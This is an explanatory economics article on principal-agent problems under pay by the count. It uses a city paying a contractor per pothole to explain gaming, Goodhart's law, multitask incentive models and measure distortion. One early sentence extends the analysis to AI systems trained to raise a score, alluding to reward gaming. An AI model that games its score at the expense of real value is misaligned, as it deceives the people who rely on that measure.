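# Principal-Agent Problems When Agents Are Paid by the Count

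## What it means to pay by the count

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to get something done, and the two want different things. The principal sets the reward, and the agent does the work and responds to the reward. Examples of principals and their agents include clients and lawyers, patients and doctors, and company boards and chief executives. An agent can also be a firm, and researchers now apply the same analysis to AI systems that developers train to raise a score.

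Different aims cause harm mainly because the principal usually cannot watch everything the agent does. Economists use the term hidden action, or moral hazard, for effort or choices by the agent that the principal cannot observe. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture in economics, sets out the standard case. The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts if it promises at least as much as the next best job. The agent then decides how hard to work. The result depends partly on that effort and partly on luck, and the principal sees the result but not the effort. Holmström warns against reading "effort" too literally, since the same analysis fits a wide range of choices that the principal cannot see.

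So the contract can depend only on what both sides can observe. A city can promise to pay a contractor according to a number, but it cannot usefully promise to pay for trying hard, because nobody could settle the resulting dispute over how hard the contractor tried.

In the simplest textbook version, that number is the principal's payoff itself, and luck is the only source of noise in it. In practice, what principals want (the value) is often something like smooth roads, educated children or loyal customers, which is hard to observe, especially by the end of the month. Principals therefore pay on a measure, an observable quantity that they hope moves with the value. A count is a measure that adds up items.

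Counts are attractive because a clerk can produce them cheaply and they are easy to check, since two people who count the same things should reach the same total. They are also hard to dispute, whereas a contractor can argue for months about whether a supervisor's rating was fair.

A piece rate is a fixed payment for each item counted, while a fixed wage does not change with the count. Piece rates have one advantage over some other ways of paying for results. Holmström describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for passing a monthly target. If the salesperson has already passed the target, or can't reach it in the little time left, it makes sense to push sales into the next month to get a head start. Under a piece rate, delaying a sale gains nothing because the sale earns the same amount whenever it comes.

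### A city, a contractor and some potholes

A hypothetical city pays a contractor $100 for each pothole filled. The contractor spends $70 on a sound repair, in which the crew cuts away the loose edges, dries the hole and compacts the asphalt. It spends $25 on a bad one, in which the crew shovels asphalt into a wet hole and drives off. The contractor has at least five ways to earn more, and the action in each row below adds exactly one to the count.

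| What the contractor does | City pays | Contractor spends | Profit | What happens to the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works harder and makes one more sound repair | $100 | $70 | $30 | One hole fewer |
| Fills a hole badly | $100 | $25 | $75 | The hole is back by spring |
| Calls one hole two | $100 for the second entry | $0 | $100 | Nothing |
| Digs a new hole and fills it badly | $100 | $35 | $65 | The surface is weaker than before |
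| Bills for a hole it never filled | $100 | $0 | $100 | Nothing |

Of the responses in the table, only harder work helps the city. The rest are gaming, which raises the measure through actions that add no value or destroy value. With these figures, every kind of gaming pays better than honest work, at least until someone is caught. The figures are made up, but the pattern is fairly general because asphalt and labour cost money, and most of the dishonest options save on one or both.

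Some tricks are much easier for the city to detect than others. An inspector who drives past can see that a hole on the bill was never filled. A bad repair is harder to catch because it looks much like a good one on the day, and by the time it fails, the contractor can blame a hard frost. The contractor may even get to fill the same hole again and bill for it again. Digging new holes removes a limit on honest work, since the weather makes only so many potholes a year. The colonial government of Hanoi had much the same problem when it paid a bounty on rats.

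Not every contractor will necessarily cheat. Holmström allows that an agent may have a moral dislike of manipulation, but he expects some manipulation anyway if the principal rewards the measure strongly enough.

The city could instead pay a fixed wage, say $2,000 a week. That would remove the reason for all four kinds of gaming, but also the financial reason to fill one more hole before going home. The piece rate has a drawback even when nobody cheats. After a mild winter there are few holes to fill, so a hard-working contractor earns little. Agents generally dislike that sort of risk and want extra pay for bearing it, so a piece rate costs the principal extra even when the count is honest. Holmström notes that most employees are on fixed pay.

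### The first statements of the problem

Doubts about counting public works are older than the economic theory. *Holding accountability to account* describes a 1938 book, *Measuring Municipal Activities*, in which Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed ways of evaluating city services, from police and libraries to public works. They concluded that quantitative measures were mostly unsuitable. Most services have several purposes, and somebody has to judge how much each one matters. If one city had better results than another, nobody could tell whether its staff had worked better or had faced easier conditions. Economists built models of this second problem, which they call hidden action, some decades later.

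In "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements" (1956), V. F. Ridgway examined organisations that used a single measure, several measures, or several combined into one score. According to a summary by the accounting scholar James R. Martin, Ridgway found cases of all three that had harmed the organisation's overall performance. In one single-measure case, Martin reports, superiors at a public employment office judged interviewers by the number of interviews they held.

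In a passage quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*, Ridgway calls quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" but objects to relying on them without knowing their side effects: "The cure is sometimes worse than the disease." According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, the most quoted point in Ridgway's paper is that even when management introduces a measure purely for information, with no reward attached, people are likely to read it as a definition of what matters in their job.

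Holmström met a related problem as a 23-year-old planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He was collecting data from the company's factories for a model that would help headquarters decide where to invest. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers to give him so that their plant would get its share of the money. They weren't paid by the number, but the numbers they reported would affect their plant's funding. He advised the company to abandon the project.

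In his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr argued that organisations routinely reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for publishing. On this view, a professor who neglects students is responding sensibly to a foolish reward, and the fault lies with whoever set it. Holmström thinks the article could have served as a warning to later firms, but that it offers little guidance on what they should do instead.

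Charles Goodhart came to the subject from monetary policy, which did not involve piece rates. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting the quantity of money. That quantity can be defined in several ways, and each country picked the definition that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975, according to Goodhart's account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the quantities the authorities had chosen. Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that this accorded with "Goodhart's Law", which holds that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies one of his two papers there as the first reference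 to the law. Goodhart meant it as a throwaway line. He has since said that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and that other people turned it into a serious part of social science.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is about evaluating social programmes. Campbell presented a version of it in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. In the paper, Campbell claims that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

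For the first part, Campbell compared the vote count with the census in Chicago. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people there trusted the census figures and suspected the votes. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the vote count, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

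The second part describes a close parallel to the pothole contract. In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, and defended this by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell also returned to the employment office. Its staff held quick, ineffective interviews when the office counted cases, and when it counted people placed in jobs, they concentrated on those who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal, as was nearly everything written on the subject by then.

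The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law came later, in Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist, was writing about the audit of British universities, which she thought had gone beyond monitoring academic life and begun to endanger it. One example was the upper second-class degree, because the more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. Strathern took the label "Goodhart's law" from Keith Hoskin, who had published a very similar sentence the year before.

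Strathern's wording changed the claim. Goodhart had described a relationship between money and income that failed when a central bank tried to exploit it. Strathern described a measure that people know others will judge them by, which is much closer to a piece rate. This probably helps explain why readers so often confuse Goodhart's law with the principal-agent problem.

### Goodhart's law without an agent

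A principal-agent problem can a occur without a count losing its meaning, and the reverse is also true. A principal-agent problem requires an agent with its own aims, but it does not require a measure. If a city pays a crew a fixed weekly wage and the crew spends its afternoons asleep in the truck, the city has a principal-agent problem even though there is no count to lose its meaning.

Goodhart's law is about a measure losing its meaning, which can happen even when nobody is working for anybody. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example in which sales of wedding rings reliably predict the number of births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without them, or have children without marrying, and the correlation collapses. The couples have not cheated, and no one offered them a reward based on ring sales. The correlation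 depended on customs that held while the statisticians were collecting their data, and the policy restricted rings without changing whatever leads people to have children.

The British episode behind the law is less tidy but supports the same conclusion. Until 1971, a cartel of the large banks kept a constant gap between interest rates on loans and deposits. A reform that year ended both the cartel and official ceilings on lending. As Goodhart (2014) recounts in *Competition and Credit Control*, banks then competed for deposits, the gap narrowed, and at times in 1972 and 1973 it turned negative, so a company could profit by borrowing money and leaving it in a deposit account. Officials called this the merry-go-round. Each such loan added to M3, the broad measure of money that served as the official index, but did little for the real economy.

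Over six months of 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%. A Treasury paper from the time attributed most of the excess over forecast to unexpectedly high bank lending, and perhaps a third of that to the merry-go-round. One way the Bank tried to restrain the banks was to make them lodge special deposits with it, but this narrowed the gap further and made matters worse. M1, a narrower measure of money, stayed close to what past relationships predicted. Goodhart still holds that much of the growth in M3 was artificial, but accepts that there was also a real and unsustainable boom.

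The companies wanted to profit from the difference between two interest rates, and M3 grew as a by-product. The Bank of England had not hired them, and they gained nothing from a higher M3 itself.

Something similar could happen to the city even without a contractor. Suppose its records show that streets were smoother in the spring after years when it ordered more asphalt, so it doubles its order. In the past, it ordered more when it had more crews to lay it. This year it has no extra crews, so the extra asphalt sits in the depot.

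The distinction affects what the principal should do next. A city that suspects its contractor can inspect the repairs, change the terms of pay or hire somebody else. None of this would help with the asphalt, because nobody has done anything wrong. In that case, the city needs to find out why the old relationship held. Paying per pothole exposes the city to both problems. The contractor has reasons to raise the count, and once it does so by cheaper methods, the past link between more filled holes and smoother streets is no longer a reliable guide.

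## How pay for quantity draws effort away from quality

A contractor paid per pothole can serve the city poorly by filling real potholes quickly and badly, even if he never reports fake ones or digs new ones. Economists were slow to explain this because the agent in their standard model of pay had only one task.

### One task: incentive against risk

Holmström sets out that model in his *Lecture Slides* (2016) for a course at MIT. The result is x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is luck and measurement error. ε has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², which is larger when the result is a poorer guide to effort. The principal pays αx + β, a piece rate of α for each unit of the result plus a fixed amount β.

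The agent's cost of effort, c(e), includes tiredness and lost time as well as money. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, so the agent works harder until the marginal cost, c′(e), equals the piece rate, α. A higher piece rate therefore gets more effort, but it also adds to the agent's risk, which imposes a further cost of ½rα²σ², where r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk.

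The principal ends up paying for both costs, so the best contract is the one that leaves the largest result after subtracting them, and β only settles how the two sides share it. If each unit of the result is worth 1 to the principal, the best piece rate is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where c″ is the speed at which marginal cost climbs. When the agent doesn't mind risk, or the measure contains no error, α is 1 and the agent receives the full value of each extra unit. If rσ²c″ happens to equal 1, the agent receives half. Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom had shown in 1987 that, under certain assumptions about risk and luck, no cleverer scheme beats this simple formula of a piece rate plus a fixed sum.

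Fixed pay is the norm, and firms often choose it even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives. The one-task model has trouble explaining this choice. It implies that the city should pay the contractor close to the full value of a repair for each hole filled, because holes are easy to count.

### Two tasks and one count

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent who has several tasks, or one task with several aspects. They introduced the idea with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking, curiosity, and skill in speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and thought a fixed wage would be better. The one-task model cannot represent the opponents'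 argument, because a teacher in that model chooses only how hard to work.

In the new model the agent chooses a list of efforts, e = (e₁, …, eₙ), which mathematicians call a vector. The whole list costs the agent C(e) and is worth B(e) to the principal, who may never be able to observe B. What the principal does observe is a set of noisy signals. In the simplest version, each task has its own signal, xᵢ = eᵢ + εᵢ, and the principal pays a piece rate αᵢ on each signal plus a fixed sum. An agent who puts some effort into every task will then satisfy

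αᵢ = Cᵢ for every task i

where Cᵢ is the marginal cost of effort on task i while the other efforts stay the same. This is the one-task condition again, with one important difference. The marginal cost of one task can now depend on how much the agent is doing of another.

Suppose the pothole job has two sides: the number of holes the contractor fills (e₁) and the quality of the repairs (e₂). The city can count holes but has no measure of quality, so the piece rate for quality is zero. The contractor therefore improves the repairs only up to the point where a little more quality would start to be a burden. That point can still be well above zero, since plenty of people would rather do a decent job than a shoddy one. For this situation, Holmström and Milgrom's formula (7) gives the best piece rate per hole:

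α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

| Symbol | Meaning in the pothole job |
|---|---|
| α₁ | The best piece rate for a filled hole |
| B₁ | What one more filled hole is worth to the city, at the same quality |
| B₂ | What a little more quality is worth to the city |
| C₁₁ | How fast the marginal cost of filling holes climbs as the contractor fills more |
| C₂₂ | How fast the marginal cost of quality climbs as quality improves |
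| C₁₂ | How much one more hole adds to the marginal cost of quality |
| r | How strongly the contractor dislikes risk |
| σ₁² | The variance of the error in the count of holes |

The contractor gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of quality for each extra hole. With no pay for quality, the contractor chooses the level of quality at which the marginal cost of quality is zero. One more hole raises that marginal cost by C₁₂, and cutting quality by C₁₂/C₂₂ brings it back to zero. The numerator of the formula is therefore the value of one more hole minus the value of the quality lost. The denominator is the same allowance for risk as before, except that the term in brackets accounts for the contractor's ability to drill more holes by lowering quality.

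Tasks are substitutes when C₁₂ is positive, meaning that more work on one makes further work on the other harder. This is usually the case when both take time from the same working day. The larger C₁₂ is, the more quality the city loses with each extra hole, and the lower the best piece rate. If C₁₂ is zero, the top line is B₁, and the city can ignore quality when it sets the piece rate.

If the lost quality is worth more than the extra hole, the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean fining the contractor for each hole filled. But a contractor can usually keep a few holes off the list at no cost, and Holmström and Milgrom point out that in such cases the best rate can be zero. This holds even when the count is perfectly accurate, which in the one-task model was the ideal case for paying the full value of every item.

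A principal can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. The city cannot measure quality, so it can encourage quality only by paying less for each hole filled, which also gives the contractor less reason to fill holes.

### When any piece rate ruins the job

Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 1 is about a more extreme case. They start by noting that bonuses for finishing on time are surprisingly rare in home remodelling contracts, even though delays can make life miserable for homeowners and a bonus would be easy to write into the contract. Such clauses are common in commercial construction.

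The homeowner can measure speed but cannot measure care, by which the paper means things like courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. Holmström and Milgrom assume that:

- The builder's cost depends only on total hours, so an hour of care is no more tiring than an hour of speed.
- The builder is happy to work up to some number of hours, T, without extra pay. Beyond T, each further hour is a burden.
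- Care is essential. If the builder spends no time on it, the job is worth nothing, however quickly it goes.

The proposition is that, among contracts with a fixed sum and a rate per unit, the best is then a fixed wage with no reward for speed, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The proof compares the three possible kinds of contract.

Under a fixed wage, the builder works T hours and has no reason to prefer one way of dividing them over another. The homeowner can therefore ask for the division that makes the job most valuable, with a value of V > 0. After subtracting the builder's cost, C(T), their combined gain is V − C(T).

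Now suppose the homeowner adds a reward for speed, however small. Only hours spent on speed earn the reward, and they cost the builder no more than hours spent on care, so the builder moves every hour from care to speed and the job is worth nothing. The builder may also work longer than T, but the cost is lowest at T, so the two sides together are left with at most 0 − C(T), which is less than they had under the fixed wage. If the builder dislikes risk, the uncertain pay makes the result even worse.

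The remaining possibility is a penalty for speed, which leads the builder to spend all their time on care. The homeowner could have asked for that division of time under the fixed wage, so the penalty gains the homeowner nothing. This completes the proof, which does not assume that the builder dislikes risk.

For example, suppose the builder is happy to work ten hours, and the value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. Under a fixed wage and an even split, the value is 5 × 5 = 25. With a reward of one cent for each hour spent on speed, the builder spends all ten hours on speed, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. A reward of $100 might persuade the builder to work fourteen hours, but 14 × 0 is still 0. The fixed wage produces more value even if the builder isn't perfectly obedient, since eight hours on speed and two on care still give 8 × 2 = 16.

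Formula (7) doesn't cover this example, because it applies only when the agent puts some effort into both tasks. Here the agent abandons one task as soon as the other pays anything.

Holmström and Milgrom use the proposition to explain why homeowners' contracts lack clauses that reward speed. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so their buyers can specify and check quality, which makes it fairly safe to reward speed. They admit it is also plausible that the clauses are missing because homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would cancel the deadline. They also observe that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality carefully.

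Better evidence comes from research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on electronic component makers, which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of which they used was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Where measurement was hard, companies tended to employ their own staff, and Holmström reports that those staff were on fixed wages while the independents lived entirely on commission. This fits the theory, but Holmström and Milgrom later built a version of their model specifically to explain these findings, so the findings are not much of an independent test. Economists have since tested the trade-off between quantity and quality more directly, including in an experiment in Chinese factories.

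Holmström sees the same pattern in BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but safety is harder to monitor, and a slight delay in repairing a backup system may not seem to matter much at the time. He thinks the pressure for measurable results was probably one of several causes.

### A modest piece rate helps and a high one harms

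The result in Proposition 1 is all-or-nothing because the builder can swap an hour of careful work for an hour of fast work with no added discomfort. Most people would find it unpleasant to rush all day. When working faster draws less effort away from care, a small piece rate can do some good.

Back on the streets, let e₁ be the number of holes the contractor fills in a week, and let e₂ be the quality of the repairs, expressed as the number of months they last. The value to the city is e₁ × e₂, the total months of smooth road. One unit of money is what the city would pay for one of those months. On the day of payment nobody can tell how long a repair will last, so the city can pay only for holes. The contractor's cost is

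C = ½(e₁ − 6)² + ½(e₂ − 6)² + ½(e₁ − 6)(e₂ − 6)

This cost is lowest, at zero, when both efforts equal 6. So on a fixed wage, the contractor fills six holes a week and the repairs last six months, for a value of 36. The two squared terms are the cost of departing from this routine. The final term makes the tasks compete, because it adds to the cost when the contractor raises both efforts and subtracts from it when the contractor raises one and cuts the other.

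Under a piece rate of α, the marginal cost of filling holes must equal α and the marginal cost of quality must equal zero:

(e₁ − 6) + ½(e₂ − 6) = α

(e₂ − 6) + ½(e₁ − 6) = 0

In the equation for quality, each extra hole shortens the life of every repair by half a month. Solving the two equations together gives e₁ = 6 + 4α/3 and e₂ = 6 − 2α/3.

| Piece rate | Holes filled | Months each repair lasts | Value to the city | Contractor's cost | Value minus cost |
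|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 1.29 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 39.7 | 1.1 | 38.6 |
| 2.25 | 9 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 3.4 | 37.1 |
| 4.5 | 12 | 3 | 36 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 54 | −54 |

The count goes up in every row. The value rises at first, peaks at a piece rate of 2.25, returns to its starting level at 4.5 and reaches zero at 9. At that rate, the contractor fills three times as many holes as at the start, but none of the repairs last.

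The total peaks because each extra hole filled adds months of smooth road but also shortens the life of the other repairs. Starting from the six holes filled under a fixed wage, one more adds about six months, and the faster pace takes half a month off each of the six repairs, so the city gains about three months. At nine holes, with repairs lasting 4.5 months each, one more adds 4.5 months and removes 4.5. Beyond that, each extra hole removes more months than it adds, and the net loss grows because the faster pace shortens more repairs.

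The city has to compensate the contractor for the extra strain, through either the piece rate or the fixed part of the pay. When the city subtracts that cost, the best piece rate is about 1.29, rather than the rate with the highest value. Formula (7) gives the same answer for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, since the denominator is then 1 and the numerator is e₂ − ½e₁, or about 5.14 − 3.86. If the contractor dislikes risk, the best rate is lower still, for example about 0.97 when rσ₁² equals 1.

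If the contractor didn't mind risk, a city that knew only the one-task model would set the rate far too high. At the start, a repair lasts six months and is therefore worth 6, so the city would offer 6 per hole. The count would more than double, from 6 to 14, but the value would fall from 36 to 28. A trial at a low rate would give little warning, because the count and the value rise together until the rate reaches 2.25.

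### What the result depends on

Pay for quantity draws effort away from quality only when the two compete for the same agent's time and effort. Even an honest contractor who is already working as hard as possible will cut quality if that is the only way to produce more. The problem shrinks if the principal can give the tasks to different people.

The case for a fixed wage also depends on the agent being willing to do some good work without incentives. In the ten-hour example, a builder who disliked work from the first minute would do nothing for a fixed wage. Rewarding that builder for speed would produce fast work with no care, which is also worth nothing. In the one-task model, the effort an agent would make without incentives does not affect the best contract, and economists usually assume there is none. Holmström and Milgrom warn that with several tasks it can matter a great deal.

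Some critics say models of this kind are irrelevant because they assume people dislike working. Holmström complains in his slides that too many papers make this claim, and he notes that the same results follow if people enjoy work up to a point and the principal wants more than that. For my reader or the homeowner, the harder assumption to accept is that a worker on a fixed wage will divide the time as the principal asks. The model also treats the willingness to do good work as fixed, so it cannot show whether a piece rate might reduce it.

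Finally, the principal must be unable to observe quality. With even a rough measure of quality, the city could pay for both. In a simple case from Holmström's slides, the city's value is the sum of what it gets from each task. Suppose a unit of either is worth 10 and the tasks compete as strongly as they do in the pothole table. If the city can measure both exactly, it should pay 10 for each. If the measure of quality is noisy enough that rσ² equals 1, the best rates are 5 for quality and 7.5 for holes. As the measure of quality gets worse, the rate for quality falls towards 0 and the rate for holes towards 5. The city should pay less for holes, even though it counts them perfectly, because its inspectors are bad at judging quality.

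According to a Saylor Academy textbook, when efforts on different tasks are substitutes, a principal who strengthens the reward for one task should also strengthen the rewards for the others, to offset the effort drawn away from them. If an agent can swap effort freely between two tasks and the principal needs both, the rates must be equal, or the agent will do only the task that pays more.

Strong incentives for quantity are less likely to cause neglect when the agent owns the asset whose value the principal cannot measure. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, which gave them a very strong incentive to sell. Managers of the company's own restaurants, which were otherwise much the same, typically had no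 explicit incentive based on sales or profit. A large bonus for this month's sales would give these managers a reason to neglect the restaurant, because they don't lose part of the value of the business when it runs down, as a franchisee does. The same reasoning may explain why a freelance writer is paid by the word and a staff reporter is paid a salary.

These conditions concern neglect, in which the agent does too little of something the count leaves out. The economist George Baker analysed the related problem of a measure that rewards the wrong actions.

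### When the tasks help each other

Tasks are complements when C₁₂ is negative, so that work on one makes the other easier. For instance, a contractor who fills more holes gets more practice, which might make sound repairs easier. The minus sign in the top line of formula (7) then becomes a plus. A piece rate for holes also raises quality somewhat, and the best rate is higher than it would be if quality did not matter.

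The table below shows the city's value at the same piece rates as before, when the tasks compete (C₁₂ = ½), when they have no effect on each other (C₁₂ = 0) and when they help each other (C₁₂ = −¼). Nothing else changes.

| Piece rate | Tasks compete | No effect | Tasks help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2.25 | 40.5 | 49.5 | 55.4 |
| 6 | 28 | 72 | 94.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 90 | 131 |
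| *Best rate after the contractor's cost* | *1.29* | *6* | *about 16* |

If the tasks don't interact, the best rate is 6, which is the value of a repair and the rate the one-task model recommends. If they are complements, the best rate is far higher, at 16. That figure is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that every extra repair is worth as much as the last. If the tasks helped each other twice as much (C₁₂ = −½), this example would have no best rate, because the city would always gain by raising the rate further. Holmström and Milgrom rule this out by assuming that further effort brings diminishing benefits, as it would in any city with a limited supply of potholes.

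The effect of paying for quantity depends on whether work on one task makes the other easier or harder for the agent. Quality and quantity were complements for the city, because a longer-lasting repair makes each filled hole more valuable, but the contractor still traded quality for quantity.

Paying teachers a bonus for test scores does damage if drilling basic skills uses up the time for creative thinking. But if children who read fluently are easier to teach to think, the same bonus could improve both. The theory is not enough to determine which is true, and the answer may well differ between classes that are struggling to read and those that are not.

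A principal who can observe success at both tasks may be able to use pay to make them complements, so that success at one makes success at the other more attractive to the agent. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, studied tasks that compete for the agent's effort but are worth more to the principal together. They found that the best contract does this by reserving its large rewards for agents who succeed at several tasks. Unlike an ordinary piece rate, such a contract can even pay less for doing better on a single measure.

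Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, modelled cases such as a manager overseeing several projects, which could be substitutes or complements. They found that effort can become too concentrated, which leads to too little risk-taking. They describe the best contracts in their model as generally "fragile", because small changes in circumstances can upset them.

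## Why a count that tracks value can still misdirect effort

A city might find that repairs did the most good in the years when crews filled the most potholes. Hard winters could explain the whole pattern. Frost opens more holes, so crews fill more of them on their ordinary rounds, and the repairs bring more benefit because some streets would otherwise be nearly impassable. The city therefore can't tell from its records what would happen if it paid by the hole and a contractor tried harder to raise the count.

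Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, worked out how a principal should pay when the measure differs from what the principal wants. The best piece rate depends on whether the agent's effort moves the measure and the value together, not on whether the two totals are correlated. Baker also showed that such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result even when the agent doesn't mind risk, so risk aversion, the one-task model's explanation, can't account for the shortfall.

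Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, illustrates the point with a company's earnings and its share price. Booms and recessions move both, so the two can be highly correlated. But this year's earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones. A manager with a bonus for earnings therefore has a reason to ignore the long run. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady earnings growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm.

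### Deriving the best piece rate

Let e be the contractor's effort beyond the ordinary rounds. One more unit of e adds Vₑ to the value and Pₑ to the count, and both effects differ from street to street. To make the two comparable, the city multiplies the count by a constant so that Pₑ averages 1, as Vₑ does. It pays b for each unit of this scaled count. The contractor learns what a street is like before deciding how hard to work there, but b is the same for all streets.

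1. On any given street, one more unit of effort raises the contractor's pay by bPₑ. If effort costs e²/2, the next unit costs e, so the contractor works until e = bPₑ.
2. That effort adds Vₑ × bPₑ to the value and costs ½b²Pₑ².
3. Averaged over all the streets, which is what E[ ] stands for, the surplus (value minus the cost of effort) is bE[VₑPₑ] − ½b²E[Pₑ²].
4. The surplus is largest when a small change in b no longer affects it, which happens at

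b* = E[VₑPₑ] / E[Pₑ²]

Because both effects average 1, the same formula can also take the form

b* = (1 + Cov(Vₑ, Pₑ)) / (1 + Var(Pₑ))

The covariance in the numerator is between effort's effect on the count and its effect on the value. It is positive if the streets where work adds most to the count are also those where it adds most to the value. The winter doesn't appear in the formula because it changes both totals by amounts that don't depend on the contractor's extra effort. The variance in the denominator lowers the rate because a contractor who can see where the count is easy to raise will put more effort there.

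### Two kinds of street

Suppose half the streets are busy and half are quiet. A unit of effort adds 1.8 to the value on a busy street and 0.2 on a quiet one. It adds 1.8 to the count where the holes are shallow and 0.2 where they are deep, since a crew can fill many shallow holes in the time it takes to fill one deep one.

Value and count agree if the shallow holes are on the busy streets. They are unrelated if depth doesn't depend on traffic, so that all four combinations of depth and traffic are equally common. They are opposed if heavy traffic wears deep holes into the busy streets and leaves the shallow ones on the quiet streets.

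| | E[VₑPₑ] | Best rate, b* | Surplus at the best rate | Share of the best possible | Surplus at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1.64 | 1 | 0.82 | 100% | 0.82 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 37% | 0.18 |
| Opposed | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 5% | −0.46 |

E[Pₑ²] is 1.64 in every row, the average of 1.8² and 0.2². The average effect of effort on the count is also the same in every row, and so is its average effect on the value. The rows differ only in which streets have which effects.

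In the opposed case, paying the full rate of 1 is worse than paying nothing. The contractor puts 1.8 units of effort into each quiet street, which costs 1.62 and creates only 0.36 of value. On each busy street, the contractor puts in 0.2 units, which cost 0.02 and also create 0.36. The average value is 0.36 and the average cost is 0.82. With no piece rate, the contractor would make no extra effort and the surplus would be zero. Any rate above about 0.44, twice the best rate, makes the surplus negative.

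This can happen even when the contractor is honest and the repairs are sound. The tasks also don't compete as they did in the multitask model, since hard work on a quiet street doesn't make work on a busy one more tiring. The city loses because it has to pay for hard work in places where that work is worth little.

Effort is misdirected because the contract pays the same rate on all streets. If the rate could differ by street, the city could pay 9 per unit of the count on busy streets and about 0.11 on quiet ones, and the contractor would put the right effort into each. A real city might be able to set rates by traffic, which it can measure, but it could hardly set a rate for everything a crew might find on arrival.

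The contractor's knowledge can therefore hurt the city. A contractor who couldn't tell the streets apart would work equally hard on all of them. The best rate would then be 1 and the surplus 0.5 in all three cases. When value and count are opposed, that is more than twelve times what the city gets from the contractor who knows the streets. When they agree, the contractor's knowledge raises the surplus from 0.5 to 0.82. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) studied managers who use private information to divide resources between things, some of which are measured better than others. They found that firms do best to hire managers who prefer the things that are measured badly. In the opposed case, that would mean a contractor who prefers busy streets.

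Suppose the example includes the winter again, with hard and mild winters equally likely. The ordinary rounds add 10 to both the value and the scaled count after a hard winter, and nothing to either after a mild one. If the city pays the full rate in the opposed case, the correlation between total value and total count is about 0.95. Someone who saw only the totals would probably call the count an excellent measure, even though paying on it destroys value.

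### Distortion and risk are separate defects

A measure can also be worth paying on when it correlates poorly with the value. The weather might affect a measure far more than the contractor does, even though each unit of effort changes the measure exactly as much as it changes the value. A contractor who didn't mind risk would then put in the right amount of effort at a rate of 1, despite large swings in pay.

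Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Distortion is the gap between how the agent's actions change the measure and how they change value to the principal. Risk comes from anything else that changes the measure.

Distortion has a neat geometric form if effort on each kind of street counts as a separate task. List the effects of effort on value as f = (1.8, 0.2) and its effects on the count as g = (0.2, 1.8), and draw both lists as arrows from the same point. Gibbons gives the best rate for an agent who doesn't mind risk as

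b* = (length of f / length of g) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the arrows. The ratio of lengths only adjusts for units. If each hour's work adds a great deal to the count and little to the value, the city should pay little per item. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case paying on the count is useless. In the street example the arrows are equally long, so the best rate is simply the cosine. The angle is 0° when value and count agree, about 52° when they are unrelated and about 77° when they are opposed.

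Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, built on Baker's work to show how the two defects combine. With independent and equally costly tasks, the surplus under the best contract is

best possible surplus × cos²θ × 1 / (1 + rσ²/|g|²)

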